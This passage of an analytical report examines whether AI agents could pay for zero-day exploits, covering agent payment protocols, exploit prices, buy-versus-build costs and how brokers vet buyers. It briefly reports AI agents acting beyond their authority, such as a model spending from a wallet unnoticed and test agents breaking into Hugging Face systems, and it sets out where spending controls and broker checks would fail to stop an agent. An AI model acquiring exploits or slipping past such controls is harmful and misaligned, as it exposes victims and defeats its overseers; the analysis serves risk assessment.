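If agents shop for exploits the same way, they will be easy to cheat, because a fraud has no exploit to prepare and can answer at once, while an honest seller may want to ask questions or test the code against the buyer's target. But Bansal and colleagues tested 2025 models on restaurant orders, and a newer agent may compare offers more carefully when a mistake is expensive. A principal could also tell it to wait for several offers.

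*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market that is closer to an exploit forum. Each buyer agent sees only the advertised quality and the price before it pays. Sellers can advertise high quality and deliver low, and buyers are told this in their instructions. A buyer's score for each purchase is the value of what it receives minus the price. In one version of the market, buyers can rely only on sellers' reputations. In another, sellers can also offer a warranty that penalizes them if they cheat.

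The same scoring rule shows how careful an exploit buyer has to be. Suppose a working exploit is worth $100,000 to an agent, a fake is worth nothing, and the price is $80,000, the asking price of the Joomla exploit that Positive Technologies found. If the agent thinks the seller is honest with probability q, its expected gain from buying is q × $100,000 − $80,000. It should buy only if q is above 80%, which is a lot of trust to place in an anonymous advert with no independent confirmation.

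Reputation can raise q, but only to a limited extent. Allen and colleagues describe "Agent Cards", in which an agent lists its own abilities so that other agents can find it, and public registries that record such claims on a blockchain. The record is permanent and visible, but the claims in it can still be false. A bad reputation also comes too late to protect a seller's first victims. Many exploit sellers are criminals who can change their names, so the problem is worse for buyers on forums.

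An agent may be able to read and test the code it receives within minutes, which is an advantage over many human buyers. This helps only if the agent can still withhold payment, which depends on the terms of the deal or on escrow.

### Paying

Allen and colleagues explain why companies are building payment systems for agents. People never took to paying a few cents for a web page because deciding whether each page was worth it was too much trouble, but an agent can decide quickly. Its user sets a policy in advance instead of approving each payment, so an agent may be able to buy something without any person looking at the purchase.

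One such system, x402, takes its name from a web error code, 402 ("Payment Required"), that the web's designers set aside for payments and that hardly anyone used. A typical payment works like this:

1. The agent asks a website for something that costs money, such as a file or an answer from a database.
2. The website replies with code 402, a price, the currency it accepts and the address to pay.
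3. The agent's software checks the price against any limits its user has set. If the payment is allowed, the agent's wallet signs an authorisation with its secret key.
4. The agent repeats its request and attaches the signed authorisation.
5. The website, or a payment company working for it, checks the signature and the funds and submits the payment to the blockchain.
6. The website sends the agent what it asked for.

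These payments are overwhelmingly in stablecoins. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, also cites a rival protocol from the payment company Stripe. Google's version, developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, uses signed "mandates", according to Bansal and colleagues. A mandate is meant to show what the user authorised the agent to do, which can give a payment company something to check.

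Tools that let AI models carry out financial transactions are spreading quickly. AISI classified more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI models to financial services by how much each one lets a model do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new interfaces let models carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, rather than only read data. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not check that the tools worked.

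Several companies along the way can refuse a payment, but each of them depends on the agent using its service.

| Who | What it can do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet provider | Refuse to sign, limit spending, or suspend the agent after unusual activity | The agent holds its own keys |
| Payment company that submits the transaction | Refuse to pass it on | The agent sends the coins directly |
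| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze coins at a particular address | The issuer doesn't know the address, the coins have already been exchanged, or the agent pays in a currency with no issuer |
| Card network or bank | Decline a payment, or reverse it after a complaint | The seller doesn't take cards |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | Demand identification before changing ordinary money into cryptocurrency, or back | The agent earns and spends only cryptocurrency |

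A wallet provider is in the best position to stop an honest firm's agent, because it can act before the money leaves. Allen and colleagues suggest caps on spending and on the number of transactions, with a "circuit breaker" that suspends an agent whose spending suddenly speeds up. A spending cap will stop an $80,000 exploit but let through one priced below the limit. The circuit breaker may also miss a single purchase that fits within the agent's normal budget.

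Stablecoin issuers can freeze an address later, but they need to know which one. Freezing works against a known broker such as Operation Zero if somebody has linked an address to it. It does little about an unknown agent paying an unknown seller for the first time. Marino and Juels add that mixing services can hide the link between payer and recipient.

Companies have more chances to block a card payment. The bank that issued the card, the card network and the seller's bank can each decline it, and the cardholder can dispute it afterwards. Because a dispute can reverse the payment, criminal sellers have a strong reason to avoid cards. Card controls are therefore more useful against purchases from legitimate businesses, such as cloud providers or software companies, than against purchases on criminal forums.

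An agent doesn't need any of these protocols to buy an exploit. They suit websites that deliver something automatically in return for a small payment. A forum seller can give the buyer a wallet address, and any agent that controls a wallet can send coins to it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) surveys agents that already sign and submit payments without a person approving each one. Of the four things a buyer needs, a way to pay is the one that agents most clearly have.

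### Molt Road

Molt Road, which got a lot of attention in early 2026, was one attempt to put all four together. It was a website where AI agents could trade with one another while people watched. *Molt Road and the Automation of Underground Marketplaces* (Cardiet, 2026), a study for the security company Vectra AI, covers the site from its launch at the end of January to its relaunch less than two weeks later.

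The site was first called Open Road. Its creator built it in less than a week and described it as "Silk Road but for agents", a reference to the first modern darknet market. Agents registered through a software interface, and the site tracked their reputations and held payments in escrow. Its categories included substances, weapons, contraband and documents. There were listings for leaked training data, forged credentials and "identity laundering", and some that would make sense only to an AI agent, such as a service for wiping memories. "Daily quests" rewarded agents for posting listings and completing sales.

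The site described its credits as fake and its listings as role-play. By 4 February, the listings had gone, and the categories had become "services", "consulting", "development", "content" and "other". The creator was talking publicly about replacing the credits with real payments, so that agents would have "skin in the game". Other people had created tokens without coordinating with the project, and some of its pages had been hijacked.

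The move towards real money went badly. On 8 February, a poster on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, reported a flaw in how Molt Road recorded withdrawals. Tokens could allegedly leave the site's treasury while its accounts showed the withdrawal as failed. The poster said they had contacted the team, received no answer, and moved the remaining funds to prevent further losses. Molt Road had not confirmed the flaw when Cardiet wrote, and the amounts seem to have been small.

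A day later, the site relaunched as a game with no tokens, wallets or real payments. Items of varying rarity arrived every 15 minutes, and agents collected them, traded them for credits, and rose through ranks with criminal-sounding names.

In an article dated 1 February, by contrast, Hudson Rock called Molt Road "effectively a black market" where agents traded stolen logins, malicious add-ons and zero-day exploits. It said agents bought the exploits automatically with the proceeds of ransomware attacks, but it did not identify an agent that had done so, a seller, an exploit or a victim.

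Cardiet's account is more convincing than Hudson Rock's. Hudson Rock published on the day it said Molt Road emerged, so agents had had very little time to extort ransoms and spend them there. Cardiet updated her article on 10 February, after the relaunch, and used archived versions of the site. She found dozens of agents at the peak. Hudson Rock's figure of nearly 900,000 active agents refers to Moltbook, not to the market.

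Cardiet calls Molt Road a prototype and argues that one developer's ability to build it in days matters more than whether the site survives. Vectra sells products for detecting attacks, so it has some commercial interest in that conclusion, but the point about speed is fair because the software for listing goods and holding payments is easy to write. Molt Road had much more trouble keeping its accounts accurate, and there is no sign that any agent on it ever received a working exploit.

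A real purchase might leave few traces. Alibaba's firewall caught ROME because of suspicious network traffic, and unusual data transfers exposed the agents in AISI's test. Buying a file takes only a few messages and one payment, which may look like ordinary business. If OpenAI needed 13 weeks to notice its own model's spending in its own logs, a criminal's agent could probably buy an exploit without anyone else finding out. The lack of a known case is therefore better evidence about agents inside companies that audit them than about criminals' agents. OpenAI's public list of misalignment incidents had 19 entries by mid-October 2026, including unauthorised access to data and unauthorised changes to business systems. The wallet incident is the closest thing to a purchase that Grigera Naón reports.

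## Whether an agent would buy when it can build

An agent that can complete a purchase still has little reason to make one if it can build the same thing for less. Buying is cheaper when:

P + S + F < C ÷ p

Here P is the seller's price, S is the cost of finding a seller and agreeing terms, and F is the expected loss to fraud. C is the cost of one attempt to build the exploit, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If an attempt costs $100 and one in five works, a working exploit costs $500 on average.

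F depends on the share of sellers who are honest, q. Suppose the agent pays upfront, recognises a fake when it arrives, and keeps trying new sellers until it gets a working exploit. It then makes 1/q purchases on average, and all but the last are fakes, so F = P × (1 − q) ÷ q. With a price of $80,000 and q at 80%, F is $20,000.

Delay and the risk of exposure can count against either buying or building. If the agent loses money each day it lacks access, a slow build costs more than the computing bill. To buy, the agent has to reveal what it wants to at least one stranger. Building can also expose the agent, because the company that supplies the AI model may notice, and so may the target's owner if the agent practises on a live system.

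### What goes into the cost of building

Published costs often cover only part of the work. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use "bugonomics" to mean the study of how a flaw's value changes when the work of finding, proving and fixing flaws gets cheaper. They are mainly interested in defenders, but an attacker has to do much of the same work. Their cost for each flaw that someone could really exploit is:

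(cost of generating reports + cost of checking them + cost of testing for exploitability) ÷ (number of reports × share that are real × share of those that are exploitable)

Suppose, using assumed figures, that an agent produces 1,000 reports of possible flaws at $2 each and checks them at $10 each, and 5% are real. It then spends $200 on each of those 50 to see whether an attacker could use it, and finds that five are exploitable. The agent has spent $22,000, or $4,400 for each exploitable flaw, although its developer could truthfully advertise that it finds possible flaws for $2 each. The agent still has to write a reliable exploit and perhaps combine it with others.

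Pesoli and colleagues also warn against treating the cost of production as the market price. An exploit's price also reflects what the buyer can do with it, how scarce it is, whether anyone else has it, the legal risk, and what alternatives exist. Some prices could therefore stay high for years even if production costs fall. Where many sellers can build the same exploit, though, competition should lower P as C ÷ p falls, and the choice between buying and building would then depend on S and F.

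### XBOW's Chrome chain

*Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how XBOW, a security company, built a Chrome exploit chain from three previously unknown flaws between 2 and 7 August 2026. The chain runs an attacker's code on a Windows computer when the user opens a web page. Google has fixed the flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, its top reward for a full chain.

XBOW used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. XBOW split the job into parallel searches with narrow goals and prepared backups, so that it could replace one part without rebuilding the rest. AI agents searched the source code, tested ideas and developed the exploits. People chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which parts to join. XBOW calculated from its usage logs that the model charges for the six days came to about $40,000.

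Dolan-Gavitt writes that before language models, a chain like this would have taken four people six to nine months. At an assumed $15,000 per person per month, their wages would total $360,000 to $540,000.

If one researcher's time costs $2,000 a day, it adds $12,000 and brings the cost of an attempt to $52,000. XBOW's success doesn't show how often such attempts fail, but if we assume that one in four works, the formula gives an expected cost of building of $208,000.

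The price is harder to estimate. Crowdfense was offering researchers $1.5 million for a full chain against desktop Chrome in early 2026, and the first row below assumes that a customer would pay the same. The second row uses Google's $250,000 bounty, because a researcher who can legally collect that amount has little reason to sell the only copy to a stranger for less. In the third row, a seller sells ten copies for $50,000 each. The assumed search cost is $10,000 in every row, and the assumed share of honest sellers is 95% in the first two rows and 50% in the third.

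| Seller | Price | Expected loss to fraud (assumed q) | Total with search | Buying is cheaper if building succeeds less often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker charging what Crowdfense offers researchers | $1,500,000 (assumed) | $79,000 | $1,589,000 | 3% |
| Researcher who wants as much as Google's bounty | $250,000 (assumed) | $13,000 | $273,000 | 19% |
| Seller of ten copies | $50,000 (assumed) | $50,000 | $110,000 | 47% |

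At broker prices, the agent should build an exploit itself unless it expects to fail about 30 times for each success. But it should buy if it can get a copy shared with nine other buyers for $50,000. Even with half the sellers being frauds, the expected cost of buying is $110,000, compared with $208,000 for building. A shared copy is worth less to a spy who wants to stay hidden for a year, since any of the other buyers could get the exploit noticed. That risk may not matter to an agent that needs the exploit for one afternoon.

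The $52,000 also leaves out the cost of what XBOW had already learned. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that the company set itself the challenge in January and that its first full Chrome chain took two months. If we assume those 60 days cost as much per day as the August sprint, the first chain cost about $520,000. At that cost, a newcomer would still do better to build than to pay $1.5 million, but would do better to buy if somebody would sell for $250,000.

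Another company, Calif, took longer. Its *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a Chrome exploit chain of five flaws that took three months of part-time work, much of it done by AI tools, and earned $117,000 in bounties.

People directed the work at both companies. An agent on its own might be much less likely to succeed, and a criminal with no experience of browsers could not make up the difference. The calculation is therefore strongest for a skilled principal working with an agent, and its most important number, p, is still a guess for an agent with no principal.

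### Evidence that building is getting cheaper

That number has probably risen quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written an exploit for a browser flaw. The exploit worked only in a test environment with some of the browser's defences removed, and Claude was not yet writing full exploit chains.

The security company Hacktron had Claude Opus 4.6 build a Chrome exploit from already public flaws. This took a week, $2,283 in model charges and about 20 hours of a person's help. At an assumed $100 an hour, that help cost nearly as much as the model. Three months later, the same tester gave a similar task to newer models. Pedhapati reports in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra needed only limited nudges to complete an exploit for the part of Chrome that displays web pages.

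Reproducing a single known flaw can cost far less. The blog Exploit Intel puts the cost at $14.38 for a Chrome flaw that attackers had already used, after six failed versions. This is one person's account of one flaw, but the figure is close to the median of $25.42 that Anyday Security measured across hundreds of flaws.

Agents have also found new flaws cheaply in software whose source code is public. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra the WordPress code and asking it for a way to take over a site without logging in. The model found one in just over ten hours, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*. The work used about $25 worth of a $200 subscription.

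That is one twenty-thousandth of the price Searchlight Cyber quotes. Even if 99 out of 100 such searches failed, a working exploit would cost about $2,500. The real computing cost may be higher, because a subscription can be cheaper than paying per use for the same work. The researcher also spent the next day working out what the model had done, which an attacker could have skipped.

#### What attackers have done

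In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit found with an attacker that Google believed had been developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a criminal group built it to get past two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computers, and planned to use it on a large scale. The evidence that AI was involved included a severity score that the model had made up. The criminals' mistakes probably interfered with the exploit's use, and Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch. The group managed to build a zero-day, but buying a properly tested one might have worked better.

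Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives the main figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September. The number of flaws disclosed each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431, so a large supply of flaws does not by itself lead to many attacks.

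Attackers used 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. If the totals include the zero-days, n-days rose from about 2.6 a month to 6.6 and accounted for more than half of the increase. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and public announcements into exploits.

An agent can learn about flaws for free from public announcements. Hacktron's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which companies use to let staff and technicians into their systems. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure. An agent that can build an exploit that quickly has little reason to buy an n-day exploit (one for a flaw that is already public), unless it wants one within hours.

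The clearest evidence on cost per break-in comes from a campaign that began on 25 September 2026. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents attack more than 1,200 shopping websites. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins.

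Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI. Across 1,200 attempts, that is roughly $4 each, close to the $5 per project reported in Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026). About 8% of attempts succeeded, so each success cost about $50.

Some of those successes may have been worth very little. SharkNinja, which makes household appliances, said the hacker reached only a separate site with product support information, and Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took overall. A buyer who pays for access to a company's main network gets more than access to a support site.

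The $50 is also an average for an attacker who doesn't care which sites it breaks into. An agent that must get into one particular company can't count on succeeding after 12 tries. If 8% of the sites had a weakness the agents could find and the others had none, repeated attacks on one of the others would never work, however cheap they were. Buying is therefore more attractive when an agent has a fixed target.

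Some agents have broken into systems without a criminal directing them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, by a route they found themselves.

### When buying still makes sense

An agent can build an exploit most easily when it can read the program's code and run its own copy. WordPress and most of Chrome's code are public, so an agent can test an idea thousands of times without anyone noticing. A firewall, a phone's radio chip or a bank's internal software is harder to examine. The agent could buy a second-hand firewall, but a person would have to receive it and plug it in. Nobody sells copies of the bank's software, so the agent would have to experiment on the live system.

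The shopping-site campaign shows that experimenting on live systems can work. But successful break-ins typically took around 23 hours of probing, which a well-defended company might notice. If the agent would lose its only chance by triggering an alert, its expected loss from detection could exceed the price of an exploit that someone else had already tested.

Vlcek argues that the most valuable flaw for attacking an ordinary company is likely to be in its remote-access equipment, file-transfer software or email system, rather than in an iPhone. Crowdfense's early-2026 offer of $100,000 for an exploit against Cisco or Fortinet equipment is much closer to what an agent might have to spend. One exploit can work against many companies using the same product, so an agent with several targets could spread the cost across them.

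Speed can also be a reason to buy. In the Chrome example, an agent whose six-day attempts succeed one time in four needs 24 days on average if it makes them one after another. Assuming access is worth $20,000 a day, the wait costs $480,000, more than twice the expected cost of the work. Parallel attempts would shorten the wait, but the agent would have to pay for all of them even if the first succeeded. BI.ZONE found that some deals on criminal forums closed in under six hours.

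This advantage applies only to exploits already for sale. A broker may take weeks to decide whether to accept a new customer, and XBOW would have finished by then. If the agent has to commission an exploit, the seller may use the same public model to write it.

Buyers also pay for reliability. An exploit that earns a bounty can still be too risky for a secret operation. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* describes a demonstration from 2025 that worked 70–80% of the time and won Google's top reward. Suppose an agent has one chance at a target worth $1 million to it. Raising the success rate from 75% to 95% would be worth $200,000.

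An agent can repeatedly test an exploit it built, but it has to rely on a seller's claimed success rate until it has the code. An agent that wants reliability therefore has little reason to buy from an unknown forum seller. It has good reason to buy from a broker with a reputation to protect, though the broker is more likely to refuse the sale.

An agent might buy part of an exploit chain and build the rest. One version of XBOW's chain nearly failed because Google already knew about one of the flaws, and XBOW had to use a backup. An agent without a backup might buy the missing link. Crowdfense prices partial chains in proportion, which suggests that there is a market for individual links and that one would cost far less than a whole chain.

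The case for buying is strongest when the seller has already got in. Pesoli and colleagues cite two large 2025 studies of breaches. Verizon found that attackers first got in by misusing logins in 22% of cases and exploiting flaws in 20%. Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for its clients, put stolen logins at 16% and exploits at 33%. The studies differ on which is more common, but both show that many attackers get in without an exploit. Another edition of *What Is a Bug Worth?* says that buyers generally pay for effects, and Ellis lists cloud abuse and identity theft among the substitutes for exploits.

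An agent may be able to steal a login itself, for example by tricking an employee. But a seller who already has one can supply it immediately, and the buyer can check it in seconds, which makes fraud easier to spot.

### The half-day

When vulnerabilities are cheap to find, an exploit that an agent buys may also not stay useful or exclusive for long. D'Antoine calls a zero-day that AI will probably expose soon a "half-day", and says it is already "halfway to n" before the researcher has found it. A customer might buy one and then see the software's maker patch it the next day, or discover that a rival has the same exploit.

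Ellis cites 2017 estimates that other people rediscovered 10–22% of flaws in a year, and treats those rates as a minimum now that researchers use AI. Even at 22% a year, a flaw has about a 98% chance of going a month without anyone else finding it. Suppose a half-day has only a 50% chance of getting through a month.

If an exploit is worth $10,000 for each month it remains secret, including the month of purchase, the ordinary zero-day is worth about $500,000 over its expected life and the half-day is worth $20,000. A shorter shelf life alone could therefore remove most of the price. Both figures are rough because the calculation ignores routine software updates, which also break exploits, and assumes that rediscovery ends an exploit's life, even though the second finder might be another attacker who keeps quiet.

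Most of that loss falls on buyers who want to keep an exploit for a long time, such as an intelligence agency that plans to watch somebody for a year. At the same assumed rate, the half-day has about a 98% chance of lasting through its first day. An AI agent ready to attack at once would get nearly all the benefit, at a price lowered by other buyers' worries that the exploit won't last.

Half-days occur in the software that AI models search best, where an agent could most easily find a flaw of its own. The agent has reason to buy a half-day mainly when it can't wait for its own search or has searched and found nothing. Sellers are also in a hurry, because each day of bargaining makes the exploit more likely to become worthless, and this could lead them to ask fewer questions.

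It is unclear how many zero-days are really half-days. Vlcek argues that people who ask the same few public models the same simple question all find the same flaws, so exclusivity lasts for "pretty much zero" time. But he also says that when his company compared different AI systems on the same code, their findings barely overlapped. If that is typical, a flaw that took a specialised system and much effort to find could stay secret for much longer than d'Antoine's term suggests. The comparison comes from a vendor, however, and independent measurements would be more convincing.

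### What price data would settle it

On present evidence, stolen logins, network access and exploits for equipment an agent can't examine look worth buying. An exploit that completes an unfinished chain may be too. Complete exploit chains for phones would also be valuable, but few agents could afford one or persuade a broker to sell it. Exploits for known flaws and for open-source software such as WordPress look like poor purchases for any agent with a capable model, although WordPress exploits made up 15% of the adverts in BI.ZONE's study.

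Ellis describes a market splitting into a few expensive exploit chains for governments and many cheap, easy-to-use tools for smaller buyers, with less in between. If he is right, an average price would not show what is happening to either group.

Advertised prices can't confirm this. According to Vlcek, the highest offers rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and $7–9 million today, but most of that rise came before AI models could write difficult exploits. Pesoli and colleagues report that Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for Chrome in 2024, twice the early-2026 figure for a desktop chain. The price may have halved, or the two offers may cover different products.

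Final sale prices for the same kind of exploit, from before and after the spring of 2026, would be much better evidence. Payer's forecast implies that these prices should fall almost everywhere, while Vlcek's implies that they should fall for flaws that any public model can find, but stay level or rise for the rest. It would also help to know how many copies each seller sold and how many worked, since a lower price could just mean that sellers had stopped offering exclusive rights.

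The failure rate is also missing. Companies publish the exploits their agents completed but seldom report the attempts that failed. Researchers could measure p in the formula by giving agents a fixed budget and a list of targets chosen in advance, including closed equipment, and then compare the results with forum prices for the same targets. If WordPress exploits sold for close to what they cost to build while firewall exploits stayed near $100,000, an agent would have good reason to build its own WordPress exploits and look for firewall exploits to buy.

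## Whether exploit brokers know who they are selling to

An AI agent that needs a firewall exploit and cannot build one might try a broker first, because a broker tests what it sells and has a reputation to protect. Brokers say they choose their customers carefully, but they publish much more about how they check exploits than how they check buyers. The best evidence on buyer checks therefore comes from a former broker, leaked emails and sales that went wrong.

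### What a broker learns during a sale

Maor Shwartz, who worked as a broker for about four years, described the business in a 2019 conference talk, *Selling 0-days to governments and offensive security companies*. He said a sale begins with first contact and a general description of the exploit. The parties then negotiate and sign a contract, and the customer tests the exploit and pays. The seller may provide technical support afterward.

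At first contact, a seller may know only what the customer has typed into a form. Zero Day Engineering sells exploit research, and its *Application Form* asks for a name, organisation, role and yearly security budget, and rejects free email addresses. It also asks whether the applicant is the final decision maker. This question is probably meant to help the sales staff, but it is the closest the form comes to asking whether a human is making the decision, and the answer is self-reported.

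Governments often hide what they want to attack when they negotiate with a broker. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) draws on interviews with about thirty people from the industry and government, many of them anonymous. Vendors told DeSombre Bernsen that some government customers won't say what kind of target they have in mind. Others buy a company's whole catalogue to conceal which exploit they want. A broker therefore can't assume that a customer is suspicious just because they are evasive.

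The broker learns more from the contract, which requires a legal name and a signature. The contract also sets which country's law applies and who is responsible for any export licence. If the customer pays by bank transfer, the customer's bank will have done its own checks, but Shwartz lists cryptocurrency as an alternative.

The customer usually gets 14 days to test the exploit, or up to 21 if it has questions. Shwartz advises sellers to get access to the customer's test environment, which would also let them learn something about the customer. Sellers don't always take such opportunities. When the spyware maker Hacking Team bought its first exploit from Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, it proposed flying him to Milan for the tests. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, a study of the company's leaked emails, found that Toropov trusted the company and let it test remotely, in that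 sale and later ones.

Some deals collapse before testing. Tsyrklevich found signs that Hacking Team never completed its $95,000 purchase of a Windows exploit.

A broker's longest contact with a customer comes through support. Sellers adapt exploits to new software versions, replace ones that stop working and sometimes run workshops. L3Harris, an American defence contractor, offers its exploit customers 24-hour support. A broker that trains a customer's engineers in person knows it is dealing with people, but one that only answers emails could be corresponding with an AI agent.

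### How Crowdfense and Desired Effect check buyers

Crowdfense's *Shaping the future 0-day market*, a slide presentation from about 2021, says the company supplies "a few selected institutional Customers" directly or through trusted partners. The outline lists a risk analysis "per tool, target, end-user", and the company says the results take account of "customer posture".

The example in the slides scores one exploit, not a customer. It gives the exploit a score out of 100 in each of five categories: the software it attacks, the type of exploit, its expected lifespan, the reliability of its source, and business conditions. A higher score means a lower risk. The five scores are 84, 72, 90, 70 and 69, and the overall score is their average, 77. The method's only question about customers is whether any are known to be interested. Interest presumably raises the score, which would make the sale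 look less risky.

Crowdfense may assess customers separately and keep the method private. It does report that, out of 100 exploits submitted, 30 reach testing and no more than five are fit for use in the field. Similar figures for prospective customers, showing how many it turned away and why, would be much better evidence of vetting than the word "selected".

Crowdfense's stated rules are mainly about countries. In 2018 its director, Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni, said that the company dealt only with countries that had a record of respecting human rights, and avoided those with revolutions or civil wars. CyberScoop's *The zero-day industry tries ‘transparency’ in Dubai* also reports that he admitted the company cannot know how customers use its tools. He would not say exactly who had funded Crowdfense. Outsiders cannot verify that a broker follows such rules, but one that did would have little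 reason to talk to an agent that represented no country.

Desired Effect, an American marketplace that opened in 2025, has a harder time knowing who its buyers are because it wants many customers. SecurityWeek's *Ethical Zero Day Marketplace Desired Effect Emerges From Stealth* lists a regional bank, a large accounting firm, an energy utility and a cryptocurrency exchange among its early partners. The marketplace had about 60 zero-days at the time.

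Its chief executive, Evan Dornbush, said in Eclypsium's podcast interview *BTS #59* (2025) that deciding who may join as a buyer is "probably our hardest challenge". Dornbush's company follows American lists of forbidden customers and tries to confirm that any business seeking an exploit is what it claims to be. To do this, he takes people out to dinner and visits their offices, which he said works well but "doesn't scale". At one working day per buyer, vetting 1,000 buyers would take one employee about four years.

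Most customers buy only a warning and advice on protecting themselves, and Dornbush is more relaxed about checking them. This made sense when writing an exploit from a warning took an expert months. AI models can now build some exploits from a maker's advisory and patch for about $25. A Desired Effect report may reveal less than a patch, but if it names the product and the faulty feature, it could save an agent much of the search. Customers who get the lighter check may be getting something nearly as useful as the exploit.

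Researchers on the marketplace can refuse certain kinds of buyer, such as companies or particular governments. But buyers and sellers are anonymous to each other, so whether a refusal is effective depends on how well Dornbush knows the buyer.

### Why these habits should exclude most agents

The small size of the trade is a stronger reason than any single check to think that brokers know their buyers. Shwartz estimated that a researcher selling without a broker had about five potential clients. He said that serious buyers and brokers mostly move in the same circles, and that "trust is everything in this market". L3Harris says it works with "select customers" that have a formal mandate for such operations. An AI agent that had never met anyone in the trade would stand out, however good its documents were.

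In the neighbouring market for tools to study iPhone software, Corellium's *How we vet our customers* says the company rejected a six-figure deal because it suspected that the customer had ties to people who used iPhone exploits in the persecution of a minority in China. Corellium chose the example itself, but it suggests that checking a customer's connections can reveal what checking its registration would miss.

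Hacking Team's own difficulties are better evidence, since the company never meant to publish them. It had government clients, but Tsyrklevich found that many exploit vendors refused to deal with it because they sold only to governments directly. Established firms such as the French broker VUPEN mostly offered it old, overpriced or second-rate exploits, and VUPEN reserved its iPhone exploits for certain customers. If a known company with an office and a sales record could not buy the best exploits, an unknown AI agent would probably do worse.

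Careful vendors kept their exploits from Hacking Team, but it got what it needed from smaller sellers. Toropov sold it Flash exploits for $39,000 to $45,000 each, and two of them stayed secret until the leak.

### IRIS C2

A buyer can also avoid a broker's checks by posing as a broker and approaching researchers, who have less time and money to investigate strangers.

IRIS C2 set itself up as a buyer of zero-days and partly finished exploits. Its X account appeared in January 2025 and gained more than 4,000 followers. Krebs on Security (2026) revealed in July 2026 that Jacob Wohl ran the business, and traced its parent company, Calvexa Group, to an address occupied by his long-time associate Jack Burkman. Wohl said Burkman had no part in day-to-day operations. Both men had pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud in 2022, after a robocall campaign that spread false claims about postal voting.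 They had called themselves "Jay Klein" and "Bill Sanders" at LobbyMatic, an earlier venture that claimed to use AI for political lobbying, and some employees learned their real names only after leaving.

The journalist behind the site, Brian Krebs, had not heard of IRIS C2 until June, when someone at a security conference told him that Wohl and Calvexa were pestering people there about selling their research. Krebs then found the address in the company's incorporation records, which any researcher could have looked up. People in the trade had noticed something odd, but it was Krebs who found out who was behind the company and made it public.

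IRIS C2 was asking researchers to sell to it, so the case doesn't show how well brokers vet their clients. It is unclear whether any of them did. Wohl said researchers regularly brought him findings, but he has a long record of making things up, and experienced sellers may have ignored him.

The case does show that a buyer can look established with little effort. A website, job adverts, a registered company and an entry on a list of federal contractors were enough to keep IRIS C2 going for about a year and a half. An agent could produce most of this, and it could probably discuss exploits more fluently than the self-taught Wohl. But Wohl could attend a conference in person, and a careful researcher might be wary of a buyer who never did.

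Impostors with more resources use the same approach. Researchers told DeSombre Bernsen that foreign intelligence officers often approach them at conferences and pretend to work for the United States or one of its close allies. Meeting a buyer face to face confirms that a person is present, but the researcher may still be wrong about whom that person works for.

### Netragard and its customer's customers

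The American broker Netragard had the opposite problem. It knew exactly who its customer was.

Netragard said it sold only to buyers in the United States. Hacking Team was Italian, so it bought through an American company, CICOM USA, with Netragard's knowledge and consent. In March 2015 Netragard's chief executive, Adriel Desautels, wrote to Hacking Team that "we do understand who your customers are" and that he was comfortable dealing with it directly.

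That July, hackers published Hacking Team's internal files. The client list in those files included governments known for imprisoning and killing dissidents. eWeek's *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research* reports that the full list surprised Desautels. According to Threatpost, Netragard said it had sold Hacking Team only one exploit, as an exception to its usual policy. On 9 July, Desautels announced that he had cut ties with the company and tightened vetting. He then decided this wasn't enough and closed the programme.

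In *Exploit Acquisition Program Shut Down*, Netragard says it closed the programme because the leak "proved that we could not sufficiently vet the ethics and intentions of new buyers". Such admissions are rare. Tsyrklevich notes that the programme later restarted.

Netragard could have known more than it did about Hacking Team's customers. In late 2012, about a year before Netragard began working with Hacking Team, the research group Citizen Lab reported that Hacking Team's software was being used against activists in the United Arab Emirates. Desautels may not have known about the other governments, but a broker that had read the public reports would have had good reason to ask for a full list of customers.

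A broker could make the same mistake with a security firm that lets an AI agent place its orders, especially if the broker shared Netragard's old view that how customers used exploits was none of its business.

### After the first sale

Hacking Team bought exploits to build into products it could sell, as many other buyers do. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) distinguishes brokers, who usually pass on a single component, from resellers, who bundle or rebrand whole products and add training or support. The Italian company RCS Lab, for example, resold Hacking Team's products to government agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. A broker may sell to a second broker, who sells to a third. Some of these businesses are one person with good contacts.

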